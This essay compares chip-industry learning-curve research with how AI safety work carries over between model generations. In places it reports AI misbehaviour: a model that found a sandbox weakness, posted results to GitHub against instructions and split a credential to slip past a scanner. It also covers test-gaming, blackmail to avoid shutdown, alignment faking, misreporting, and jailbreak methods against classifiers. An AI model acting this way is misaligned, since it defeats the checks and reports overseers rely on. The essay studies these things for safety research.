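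Engineers at IBM's plants in Vermont and Germany, by contrast, exchanged information about their yields. This lets plants learn from each other without being identical, but engineers have to work out whether a remedy found in one plant will work in the other. That may be slower than copying, though engineers who have to understand why a remedy works may be better able to adapt it to the next chip.

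Research on other factories suggests that explanation alone is not enough either. According to Lapré, projects in the tyre-cord plant that produced both an explanation and a working method reduced waste faster, while those that produced an explanation but no working method slowed improvement. Many of the latter came from central research staff whose ideas were not ready for full-scale production.

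### Making old and new products together

Hatch and Mowery found that introducing a new process disrupted learning on the processes a fab was already running, because engineers left those processes to fix problems with the new one. Appleyard and colleagues add that yields can fall on both old and new products, and that the losses are greater when a fab introduces several processes at once. Some improvements in a new process also work on the old one, but at first the losses outweigh them.

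Egelman, Epple and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion about overlap between generations in *Learning by Doing in a Multiproduct Manufacturing Environment*, a working paper later published in a journal as *Learning by Doing in Multiproduct Manufacturing* (2017). They studied one manufacturer of high-technology hardware components, using ten years of weekly production and staff records, surveys of managers and engineers, and long periods of direct observation. The factory was more productive when it made several generations of its main product family at the same time, which the researchers attribute to the firm's ability to build on old knowledge and apply it to new products.

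They found no significant transfer between the main family and the factory's other products. Productivity fell when many buyers wanted customised versions of a product. A factory may therefore learn much from successive versions of one product but little from making something unrelated or making small changes for each customer. This is evidence against the broadest claim for DRAMs as "technology drivers", that they lowered costs across nearly all of a firm's product lines. But it comes from one factory making different components, so it isn't conclusive for chips.

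The two findings on overlap are compatible if the disruption comes mostly when a firm introduces a new product and the benefits come in the years when it makes both the old product and the new one. Some of the factories may also have been shorter of engineers than others. Alternatively, managers may keep two generations running when both are going well. Overlap would then accompany high productivity without causing it, though the direct observation makes Egelman and colleagues' explanation more credible than the production records alone would.

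Disruption also complicates the price-based estimates. When a firm makes two generations of chip at once, it may learn something useful for the new chip from each additional old one, but making the old one may also keep engineers from working on the new one. A regression on output measures only the net effect, so estimated carry-over could be close to zero even if actual carry-over is substantial.

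### TSMC's comparisons of successive processes

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, publishes comparisons of defect density across its processes, which it names N7, N5, N3 and N2, from oldest to newest. The comparisons align the processes by the date each entered mass production. AnandTech's *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* reported one in which N5 had a lower defect density than N7 had at the same stage. N7 had reached 0.09 defects per square centimetre three quarters after mass production began. In the simple model above, that would give a yield of about 91 percent for a one-square-centimetre chip.

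N2 is a more interesting case because it uses a new type of transistor. In N7, N5 and N3, the gate that controls the current covers three sides of a thin vertical fin. In N2, it surrounds a stack of horizontal sheets. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* reported in 2025 that N2 had fewer defects two quarters before mass production than any of the three earlier processes had at that point. TweakTown's *TSMC's new 2nm node progressing smoothly* reported that N2 was better than N3 and N7 but only level with N5. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the Numbers* reported that TSMC claimed at its April symposium that N2's defect density was also coming down better than N3's had.

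The change of transistor evidently did not return TSMC to the defect levels its older processes had at the same stage. One would expect this if much of the company's skill in running machines, controlling particles and diagnosing faults had carried over. But N2 might also have done well because TSMC bought better equipment, assigned more engineers or processed more test wafers before production. The chart does not compare TSMC with a firm that attempted N2 without having made N3.

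Lining the processes up by production date causes another problem, because TSMC chooses the date. Suppose a foundry always begins mass production when defect density falls to 0.3. Its processes would all look equally good at that point, even if one had taken two years to develop and another five. The chart would not show whether experience had shortened development. A foundry that became more cautious and waited for a density of 0.2 would seem to have learned more, when it had only started production later.

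In *Optimized for Mobile and AI*, TSMC describes the yield of A14, the process after N2, as ahead of schedule and cites its experience in designing chips and processes together for the new type of transistor. That is a plausible form of carry-over, but its contribution is impossible to judge without knowing how demanding the schedule was.

### How experience decays

Experience can be lost when a process or factory changes, but it can also fade with time, as people leave or forget what they once did. Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* (2000) examines this in the production of Lockheed's L-1011 TriStar airliner. On an ordinary learning curve, each aircraft takes fewer hours of labour than the last. At Lockheed, the hours fell at first but rose again after production slowed in the mid-1970s.

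Benkard explained this with an experience stock that shrinks unless the firm keeps producing:

experience this month = share retained × experience last month + last month's output

He estimated that about 96 percent of experience survived each month, which leaves about 61 percent after a year without production. On a learning curve with a 20 percent learning rate, that loss raises unit cost by about 17 percent. He also found that experience carried over only partly between versions of the aircraft, even though a later, shorter version had much in common with the original.

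Forgetting could also explain the finding that only experience with the previous generation matters. If chip makers forgot at the same rate as Lockheed, about 23 percent of their experience would remain after three years, the usual gap between DRAM generations, and about 5 percent after six. Cabral and Leiblein found no effect of experience with older technologies, and Siebert found none from two generations back. At that rate of forgetting, both results might reflect the time that had passed rather than the change in technology. In Irwin and Klenow's model, the stock of experience never shrinks, so their results cannot show whether old knowledge no longer applies or the firm has lost it.

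Chip makers probably forget more slowly than aircraft makers do, as long as they keep running the same process. Much of the skill in assembling an airliner belongs to the workers who do it by hand, and a firm loses that skill when it lays them off or moves them to other jobs. In a fab, machines perform most of the operations, and their settings remain when an operator leaves. The knowledge most at risk belongs to the engineers who found those settings. A fab can run for years without that knowledge, and the company may notice the loss only when it has to develop the next process.

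## How the chip measures translate to AI safety

AI developers replace their products much faster than memory makers did, who introduced a new DRAM generation about every three years. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Claude's developer, Anthropic, mentions releases in May, September and November 2025. Before each release, the developer tries to make the model behave acceptably, using the data, training methods, safeguards, tests and staff skill it has built up. To measure how much of this helps with the next model, a researcher needs substitutes for the chip studies' two measures, unit cost and cumulative output.

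### Two outcomes in place of unit cost

One substitute for cost is the new model's failure rate on a fixed test, measured before anyone has done safety work specific to that model. The test might contain 1,000 scenarios, such as requests for help with a cyberattack or tasks on which the model could cheat. The developer applies its existing safety data and methods unchanged, runs the test, and records the share of scenarios in which the model behaves unacceptably. This failure rate resembles the share of faulty chips on a factory's first wafers.

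Another measure is the effort needed to bring the model to a fixed standard, such as a failure rate of 2.5 percent. This resembles the work a chip maker does before its first sale. The price studies could not observe that work.

Suppose that without carry-over a new model would fail 20 percent of the scenarios, and that every 1,000 hours of safety work would halve the failure rate but could not bring it below 1 percent. The table shows how each benefit that the federal working group claimed for memory chips in 1987 would change these invented figures.

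| | Initial failure rate | Hours to reach 2.5% | Hours to reach 1.25% | Lowest achievable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry-over | 20% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 1% |
| Better start | 10% | 2,000 | 3,000 | 1% |
| Faster improvement | 20% | 1,500 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Better end point | 20% | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% |

The initial failure rate shows only whether a generation starts out better. The hours of effort needed to reach a standard also show whether it improves faster. Measuring those hours at two standards separates the two benefits, because a better start saves 1,000 hours at either standard, while faster improvement halves the hours.

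A better end point can be detected only if the standard is stricter than 1 percent, which a model without carry-over could never meet. In the earlier memory chip example, this benefit was worth about 30 cents a chip. In safety, it could matter more than the other two benefits, because the failures that remain after all the work are the ones that reach users.

### Safety work as the experience stock

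The number of units made has no good counterpart in AI. A developer trains a model once and then copies it, and learns nothing from another million conversations if nobody examines them. Hatch and Mowery found that chip factories learned more through deliberate engineering than through volume, so hours of safety work may be a better measure. These hours include time spent finding failures, preparing training data to correct them, and building safeguards and tests.

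AI developers still need their models to be used, much as engineers in a chip factory need wafers to experiment on. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, partly by releasing it and studying what happens. But engineers learn from what they do with the failures they find.

With hours in place of chips, Irwin and Klenow's stock becomes:

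experience = [own work on the new model + w × others' work] + ρ × [own work on the previous model + w × others' work on their previous models]

The other terms translate as follows.

| Chip studies | AI safety |
|---|---|
| Generation | A major model release and its variants |
| Unit cost | Initial failure rate, or hours needed to reach a standard |
| Cumulative output | Cumulative hours of safety work |
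| Learning rate | Percentage fall in the failure rate when experience doubles |
| Carry-over coefficient, ρ | Value of an hour's work on the previous model, in hours of work on the new one |
| Cross-firm weight, w | Value of another developer's hour relative to one's own |
| Incumbent's private lead, ρ × (1 − w) | Value of an hour's work on the previous model beyond what a newcomer gains from it |

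Suppose a developer spent 10,000 hours on its previous model. It brings the new one to the standard in 2,000 hours, but would have needed 5,000 if it had inherited nothing. The 10,000 hours of old work saved 3,000 hours, so ρ is 0.3. If old work acts as a head start, this calculation doesn't require prices, markups or an assumption about the exact shape of the learning curve. It does require the 5,000-hour figure, which a developer never observes in the normal process of releasing models.

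Hours are an imperfect unit because some are much more productive than others. In *How learning by doing is done*, von Hippel and Tyre (1995) studied learning through 27 problems with new process equipment. A developer could similarly count the distinct failures it has found and fixed. That count would leave out unproductive hours, but it would give trivial and difficult repairs the same weight.

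Researchers also get more done in an hour as their tools improve. Leike reports that Claude went from writing little of his team's research code in early 2025 to writing almost all of it. In an informal poll late that year, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 percent of their staff to keep such tools. Better tools alone might therefore explain a fall of up to a quarter in the hours spent on a new model.

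Sometimes the tool is the previous model, which has no parallel in a chip factory. OpenAI, for instance, has used GPT-4 to help develop content policies and make moderation decisions. This help comes from the previous generation, but an equally capable model from another company might have provided it too. Researchers have to decide in advance whether to count it as carry-over.

### Where the comparison fails

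Intel had to match the bends in its pipes to reproduce a process at another factory. An AI developer can copy a dataset, a test or a training script exactly and at almost no cost, and the copy does not decay. This should make carry-over stronger in AI than in chips. But the developer applies the copy to a new model, which is more like running an old recipe on a new machine than copying a whole factory.

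Copying can also pass on faults. While preparing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that one dataset had made the model much better at recognising tests. According to Leike, the company removed the data, and the finished model was less aware of being tested and better behaved. If nobody had noticed, later models could have inherited the problem.

A more capable successor can also fail in ways that its predecessor could not, so experience with the predecessor carries over less well. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated computing environment, but this one often looked for a way out. In one task, its users told it to post the results only to Slack, an internal messaging service. It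 instead followed conflicting instructions in the task's public documentation, spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, and submitted the results to GitHub, a public website for software.

In another case, a scanner blocked the model because its code contained an access credential. The model split the credential into two disguised fragments that the program rejoined when it ran. OpenAI's existing tests had not caught such behaviour. The company paused access to the model, wrote new tests based on the incidents, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions rather than each action separately.

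The old test might have shown excellent carry-over for this model, because it covered only failures that earlier models were capable of. A fixed test therefore tends to overstate carry-over when capabilities change. Chip makers face a milder version of the problem, because new kinds of fault still appear as dead chips in the final test.

Attackers weaken the comparison further because they adapt to safeguards, whereas dust does not adapt to a cleaner factory. People who want prohibited help from a model can study its safeguards, share whatever works and try it on the successor, so their experience carries over too. A safeguard that stops 99 percent of attacks at release may stop fewer a year later, even though nobody has changed it. The developer may then need to do more work on each model just to keep the failure rate level, although its old methods still work as well as before against the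 old attacks.

Safety tests are also less conclusive than chip tests. A buyer can quickly find out whether a memory chip stores data, but a model may behave well in a test and badly elsewhere. Suppose a model behaves unacceptably in 10 percent of cases and a test detects 80 percent of those cases. The measured failure rate is 8 percent. If its successor behaves just as badly but the test detects only 40 percent of the cases, the measured rate falls to 4 percent although the successor is no safer.

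Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, expects this problem to grow. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he argues that more capable models will be better at appearing well behaved in tests. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports that the company can rely less and less on reading its models' written reasoning, because newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Leike is more reassuring about the Claude models released in 2025. His team took measurements inside the models and estimated that recognising tests had played a minor part in their better test results compared with real improvement, though he says he cannot speak for other companies' models.

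Finally, published safety methods reach competitors. OpenAI says it shares its safety research and test suites so that the whole field can use them. A method can spread even when its developer tries to withdraw it. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission that its model had made without permission, but six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The submission contained a way to train models faster, but a safety method could spread the same way. The weight w may therefore be higher for published safety work than the roughly one third Irwin and Klenow found for chips.

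This matters more for who benefits than for how much experience carries over. Leaks weakened the case for subsidising chip makers, but the public gains when useful safety methods leak, because it has an interest in every developer's models being safe.

### How a falling failure rate can mislead

Suppose a developer reports a failure rate of 12 percent for one model and 3 percent for the next, and credits the drop to the safety methods it carried over. Suppose also that those methods contributed nothing.

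Half of the scenarios in the first test were hard, with a failure rate of 20 percent, and half were easy, with a rate of 4 percent. For the next model, the developer changes the mix so that only a quarter are hard. The developer also doubles its safety work, which removes a quarter of the remaining failures. Half of the failures still left occurred because the old model misread long instructions, which the new model reads correctly because it is more capable in general.

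| Change | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Previous model | 12% |
| Easier mix of scenarios | 8% |
| Twice as much safety work on the new model | 6% |
| Better understanding of instructions | 3% |

The failure rate has fallen by three quarters with no carry-over. Published results could also hide real carry-over. If the developer had instead made every scenario hard, and its inherited methods had halved the failure rate on hard scenarios from 20 to 10 percent, its published failure rate would have fallen only from 12 to 10 percent.

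General capability is particularly hard to separate from safety. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) combined twelve capability benchmarks into one score and compared it with safety benchmarks, mostly across 26 chat models. Scores on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations that researchers use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 0.79 with the capability score, while the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. On this evidence, MT-Bench measured much the same thing as the capability benchmarks.

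The models are now old, and a correlation does not prove that capability caused the better scores. Companies that spend more on computing power may also spend more on safety. Still, given this result, a developer cannot assume that a better score on a safety test came from its safety work. Pachocki says concrete progress on alignment has generally been "very intertwined with general AI progress". For example, reading a model's written reasoning became a useful way to monitor it only after developers had built models that reason in writing.

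### A study that could estimate carry-over

A developer could avoid most of these problems by putting one new model through post-training twice. Post-training follows the initial training on text and shapes how the model behaves. Both versions would start from the same initial model, and therefore with the same general capability. One team would receive the safety data, training code, safeguards and tests from the previous generation, and the other would have to build its own. Each team would record the hours and computing power it needed to reach the standard.

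Experienced engineers would complicate the comparison, because they remember what failed last time even if they cannot see the old files. The study therefore needs both experienced and new staff on each version. The results, in hours, might look like this:

| | Inherited material | No inherited material |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced staff | 2,000 | 3,500 |
| New staff | 3,000 | 5,000 |

In this invented case, files alone save 2,000 hours and experience alone saves 1,500. Together they save 3,000 instead of 3,500, because some of what the staff remember is also in the files. Teams differ in ability and luck, so the developer would need several teams in each group, and might have to use smaller models to afford them.

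Somebody outside the teams should write the final test before work begins and keep it hidden from all of them. The test should score old kinds of failure separately from those that only the new model is capable of, since experience could carry over strongly for one and not at all for the other. Real incidents are a good source of test scenarios. OpenAI found that when its model improved on tests based on such incidents, it also behaved more safely in actual use.

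Attackers with the same skills, tools and number of hours should test each version. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, suggests giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, because real attackers may try much harder than a developer's own testers. In a study of carry-over, those advantages must be the same for every version. The developer would still have to test its chosen version against the newest attacks to find out whether it was safe to release.

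Some developers try to improve behaviour during the initial training, for instance by adding suitable text. Because the versions being compared would share the same initial model, the study would miss any carry-over from that work. The initial training text may also include published safety research and discussions of earlier models, in which case even the version with "no inherited material" would inherit something. Both problems would make the estimate too low. To measure the missing carry-over, the developer would have to repeat the initial training as well, which would cost much more.

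Outside researchers could also compare newcomers with companies that have made earlier models, using the same test and attack effort for each. This would be cheaper and would cover different ways of working. But newcomers read published research and hire experienced engineers, so the comparison would measure only the established companies' private lead, not all carry-over. In the earlier 1M chip example, carry-over saved a firm 14 percent of its costs, but the incumbent's lead over a newcomer was worth only about 3 percent. There are also few leading AI developers, and even with an average of 18 firms per chip, Irwin and Klenow could not get precise estimates for some generations.

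### What developers and researchers expect

Many published arguments for carry-over depend on AI progress being gradual. Shah and colleagues assume that capabilities will not jump sharply when computing power and research effort rise gradually, although progress could still be fast in calendar time. They plan for capabilities that could plausibly arise over the "next several scales" and leave more powerful systems for later. Their approach relies on testing each generation to find assumptions that no longer hold.

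Leike similarly expects developers to adapt their safeguards a little at a time. He reports that simple interventions have been very effective. In 2025 Anthropic added training data to prevent agentic misalignment, in which a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative, such as blackmailing people to avoid a shutdown. The measured rate of these actions was almost zero for Sonnet 4.5 and later models. He notes that OpenAI's and Google's models improved at about the same time, which could mean that safety methods spread between companies or that general progress helped all of them.

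Some researchers are more confident. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current strategies would be enough. He argues that developers can fail many times and learn from their failures, because models improve too smoothly for any one model to gain a decisive advantage. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50 percent to 5–8 percent, even assuming no further progress on alignment. An online essay, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, argues that today's ordinary training could plausibly keep models following instructions even when they have far more power to act.

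The essay's title responds to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, from the book's online supplement, they distinguish the period before an AI could kill its operators from the period after. Developers can test a method only in the first period, but it has to work in the second. They argue that giving a weaker model fake opportunities to escape doesn't solve the problem, because a model that believes in them differs from one that can recognise real ones. A comment on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* adds that a method must work in both periods even if progress is gradual. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* is also sceptical that methods will carry over, because nobody can predict the properties of a system that can outthink its designers.

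These arguments mostly concern systems far more capable than today's, and the two sides disagree less about those systems than they first appear to. Leike says that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because they can understand what current models do, and that many present methods "won't work the same way" once researchers can no longer understand the models. OpenAI calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones. According to Transformer, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also expects much to break down once models are far beyond human ability.

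Experience can carry over to a distant generation through the generations in between. Chip makers keep using and correcting their methods of keeping wafers clean, and AI developers could do the same with their safety methods from one model to the next, as long as they can see each model's failures and survive them. Yudkowsky and Soares object that this condition will eventually stop holding.

Hubinger thinks current models are fairly well aligned but that developers have not yet reached the hardest cases. He worries most about training models extensively on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because this rewards gaining resources and influence. A model trained this way might pretend to share its developer's goals to protect its own, and rewarding good results would then no longer correct it.

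OpenAI's long-running model is partial evidence for both sides. It behaved in ways that existing methods had not prevented, as the sceptics would expect. But it openly stated that it was getting around the scanner. When engineers replayed a small set of the incidents, their new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour than before, and the engineers judged everything missed to be of low severity. The case provides little evidence about a model that hides what it is doing.

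Pachocki describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but believes that no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

Carry-over may also depend on the kind of safety work. Hubinger expects it to become harder to oversee models by watching their behaviour, but sees no fundamental reason why examining their internal workings must become harder as they grow more capable. If he is right, an hour spent on tools for looking inside a model could help far more with later models than an hour spent on behavioural tests, and a single value of ρ would not capture this difference.

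## Safety training and safeguards in successive models

Some safety work is separate from the model it protects. A safeguard classifier, for example, is a second model that checks the main model's inputs and outputs and blocks prohibited content. A developer can use the same classifier with its next main model, so classifiers ought to carry over better than most safety work. Anthropic has published figures for several versions of one classifier design.

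### Four versions of a classifier

Anthropic trains its Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples based on a "constitution", a written set of rules about content. The classifiers are mainly meant to stop universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get a model to answer most of the dangerous questions in a field such as chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a version meant to be practical for everyday use increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations.

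The original design had one classifier for the user's messages and another for the model's answers. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, report that testers got past it in two ways. They scattered a dangerous request across harmless-looking text, or had the model phrase its answer so that nobody could recognise it without seeing the question. Anthropic then changed the design in three steps:

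1. It replaced the two classifiers with a single one that reads the question and the answer together.
2. It put a cheaper classifier in front, which passes only about a tenth of the traffic to the more accurate one.
3. It replaced the cheaper classifier with a probe, a tiny classifier that reads the main model's internal activity. This costs almost nothing, because the main model has already done the computing.

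The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got a system to answer more than five of eight dangerous questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would.

| System | Model protected | Relative computing cost | Share of ordinary traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
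| Question and answer together | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
| Cheap classifier first | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe first | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

Cunningham and colleagues report that the newest system uses about 40 times less computation than the second, which used 50 percent more than the first. Compared with the first system, the reduction is about 29-fold. If the first system added roughly as much computation as the one in the 2025 paper, the newest adds less than 1 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

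The fall in refusals is harder to credit to the new design. Cunningham and colleagues compare their 0.05 percent with the 0.38 percent from 2025, but their rebuilt version of the old design already refused just 0.073 percent. Most of the improvement therefore came before any of the three changes. The two studies also used different measures, extra refusals per conversation in one and refused queries in the other. Some of the refusals were presumably justified.

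The evidence on resistance is weaker still because serious vulnerabilities are rare. Testers found 18.7 per million queries in the first system and 5.1 in the last, but the second rate is based on a single discovery. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, chance would produce a difference at least this favourable to the new one about one time in seven. Pooling the three newer systems lowers that to about one in twenty. But Anthropic changed the questions and the rewards for testers along the way, which could also have affected the rate.

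Anthropic reused much of its earlier work. Its classifier for users' messages turned out to be good at judging whole exchanges too, so the company used it for that without any special training. The method of generating training examples also stayed much the same. Probes carry over less directly. Each probe reads the internal activity of a particular model, so a new model needs a new probe. The old training examples still work, however, and in one experiment a quarter of them was enough. Chipmakers likewise need new photomasks for the next chip but can still use their skill in making them.

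Other gains came from general progress. The second step cut the computation required by a factor of 5.4. Of that reduction, a factor of three came from updating the more accurate classifier, which Anthropic built on a newer model and ran more efficiently. Anthropic may also have learned from a rival, since Cunningham and colleagues note that OpenAI had described a similar two-stage system.

Sonnet 4.5 thus had a better start than Sonnet 3.7 because protection that needed much less compute was available for it. Cunningham and colleagues do not say how many hours of engineering each version took, so we cannot use these results to show that improvement became faster or to calculate the carry-over coefficient ρ.

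### How long an expert needs to break in

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures a model's resistance to jailbreaks by how long its experts take to find a universal one. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the first to answer questions about biological misuse, and more than 7 hours for the second, roughly 40 times as long. The Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested.

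These figures are hours spent attacking, so they measure how good the finished safeguards were, not how much work went into building them. The 10 minutes also leave out most of the work of the attack, because the expert used a weakness that was already public, while the second system required the expert to invent something new. If finding the public weakness had taken three hours, the full effort would have been 3 hours and 10 minutes, and the second system would have been only about twice as hard to break. Closing known weaknesses is still a real improvement, since most attackers would try those first.

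The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, an announcement of the findings, says the increase happened "between model generations". The Institute's own report doesn't make this claim, name the systems or say that one developer made both, so the difference could just as well be due to one company being more careful than another. It attributes the progress to additional layers of protection at several companies, including Anthropic's classifiers. The comparison therefore shows that safeguards can improve greatly within six months, but it is not evidence that each generation starts out better or improves faster than the last.

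### Copying fine-tuning to a new model

A more direct way to carry over old work is to copy it into the new model. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that its developer adjusts in training. Fine-tuning, which is a large part of post-training, changes the weights that the model had after its initial training. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, calculated those changes for one model and added them to its successor:

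change = fine-tuned old model − untuned old model

new model = untuned new model + change

This takes no further training, but every weight in the old model needs a counterpart in the new one. Lin and colleagues tried it with the 8-billion-weight versions of Meta's Llama 3.0 and 3.1. The table gives percentage scores on tests of school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), graduate-level science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and following instructions (IFEval).

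| Test | Llama 3.1, untuned | Llama 3.1 with changes copied from 3.0 | Llama 3.0, Meta's own tuning | Llama 3.1, Meta's own tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 56.6 | 79.8 | 81.1 | 86.5 |
| MATH | 19.3 | 29.9 | 28.8 | 50.3 |
| GPQA | 21.9 | 32.6 | 31.5 | 31.3 |
| MMLU | 66.8 | 65.1 | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| IFEval | 36.4 | 83.3 | 76.6 | 80.5 |

The copied changes turned a model that barely followed instructions into one that followed them slightly better than Meta's own version. On the other four tests, however, it scored within about a point and a half of the old fine-tuned model, so it gained little of what Meta later achieved with better post-training. On MATH, it scored 20 points below Meta's version.

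Copying old changes also doesn't help once the new model outperforms the fine-tuned old one. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.0 in three languages and copied the resulting changes to Llama 3.1. For Turkish, this raised the score from 27.7 to 43.2 percent. For Sinhala, Llama 3.1 already scored 33.0 percent without the changes, higher than the fine-tuned Llama 3.0, and adding them lowered its score slightly.

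Copying fine-tuning changes from one model to another fails when the models are too different. Lin and colleagues tested this with snapshots of one model, OLMo 2, taken at five points in its initial training. The first three come from a long stage of training on general web text, and the last two from a short second stage on higher-quality and more technical material. They fine-tuned each snapshot on the same mathematics problems, then copied the changes to the others. The last snapshot scored 65.5 percent on GSM8K before fine-tuning and 75.5 percent after its own fine-tuning.

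| Source of the copied changes | Changes copied, no further training | Changes copied, then fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| First snapshot | 19.6 | 78.6 |
| Second snapshot | 17.3 | 78.7 |
| Third snapshot | 70.3 | 78.8 |
| Fourth snapshot | 77.1 | 77.2 |

Changes copied from the fourth snapshot worked better than the model's own fine-tuning, while those from the first two did great damage. Lin and colleagues conclude that copying works best between models that are "linearly connected", meaning that the straight line between their weights does not pass through much worse models. A new generation trained from scratch may not meet this condition, even if it has the same number of weights.

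The last column is more encouraging. Once the researchers fine-tuned the combined model, even the harmful changes led to a better result than fine-tuning alone. In the terms of the federal working group's claims about memory chips, the combined models improved faster and reached a better end point, and with the first two snapshots they did so despite a much worse start. But a model with copied changes has in effect gone through the mathematics problems twice, once through the snapshot that supplied the changes and once itself, so some of the gain may come simply from more training.

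Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned each snapshot in turn and passed the accumulated changes to the next. This raised the third snapshot's score to 67.0 percent, compared with 62.7 percent using only the second snapshot's own changes. For the fourth and fifth snapshots, using the accumulated changes made a difference of 0.3 points, up for one and down for the other. As in the chip studies, work from before the previous generation added little of its own in most cases.

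None of these tests measured safety. Instruction-following helps a developer make its model obey rules, but a model that follows instructions well may also follow harmful ones. Meta's fine-tuning presumably included training to refuse dangerous requests, so the copied changes should contain some of that training. The mathematics results don't establish that refusals transfer equally well, because a small loss of accuracy lowers a mathematics score by only a few points, while an attacker needs to find only one gap in the refusals. *ParamΔ for Direct Weight Mixing* (2025) similarly claims that adding old changes to a new model can replace post-training at comparable performance, but that claim is also about general performance.

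### Copying safety on its own

Other researchers have tried to copy only the part of the training that makes a model safe. *EnchTable* (2025) extracts a set of safety changes from a well-behaved model and merges it into models that others have fine-tuned for particular tasks. *SafeGene* (2026) does something similar with a small add-on module. In both cases the models share an architecture (the arrangement and size of their layers), so they are not successive generations. The methods are closer to Intel's copying of a process between factories than to the development of the next process.

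*Turning the Spell Around* (2025) takes a single direction in one model's internal activity, which the researchers associate with safe behaviour, and applies it to another model. Both models need internal layers of the same width. No two of the models the researchers first considered matched, so they added two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. Each became safer with the other's direction, and the smaller one gained more from the larger one's direction than from its own. Both sizes belong to the same generation, so the result doesn't show that the method works across generations. The difficulty of finding a matching pair suggests that a change of generation would often rule the method out.

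Copying behaviour instead of weights avoids this restriction. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (Shang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts with a small model whose makers had built safety into its initial training by rewriting risky web pages and turning the worst ones into refusals. Fine-tuning an ordinary model on something harmless, such as mathematics, can undo much of its safety training, but it does less damage to the safety of a model that learned it from the start. The drawbacks are that the initial training is expensive and the model is less capable.

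Shang and colleagues used this model as a teacher. An ordinary model, the student, wrote answers to prompts from the teacher's safety training. At each word or fragment of a word, the teacher supplied probabilities for what should come next, and training moved the student's probabilities towards them. The student therefore received corrections on its own mistakes instead of imitating answers it would never have written.

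After the researchers fine-tuned the student on mathematics, the average success rate of attacks on four safety tests rose by 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 for a model with ordinary safety post-training. The student also kept most of its general ability, averaging 48.20 percent, compared with 27.42 for the teacher. The method also worked on larger Llama models, although their architecture differs from the teacher's.

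This is good evidence that a later model can reuse expensive safety work. The student's safety decays more slowly, a benefit that the working group did not list. But the teacher was not the student's predecessor, and all the models were small, with at most 8 billion weights. The tests covered harmful requests in conversation. An old model may be a poor teacher for a successor that works alone for hours, because the old model could not recognise misbehaviour in tasks it does not understand.

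### Behaviour from release to release

Experiments on small models can isolate what carries over, but they do not show how the largest models behave when a company applies everything it has learned. The main evidence on that question is the tests that developers publish with each release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, has sections on whether the model respects warnings, deceives users about its coding work or misbehaves in realistic work environments. The table shows the direction of change over OpenAI's 2026 releases and also includes GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released.

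| New model | Compared with | Better or similar | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Better at resisting jailbreaks and at behaving responsibly in workplace and browsing tasks | More unauthorised attacks in a UK government simulation |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Less likely to give up on hard tasks | Staying within its authority; reporting its actions accurately |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Similar on most alignment tests | Leaving known obstacles out of its reports; resisting jailbreaks, which OpenAI only partly corrected |

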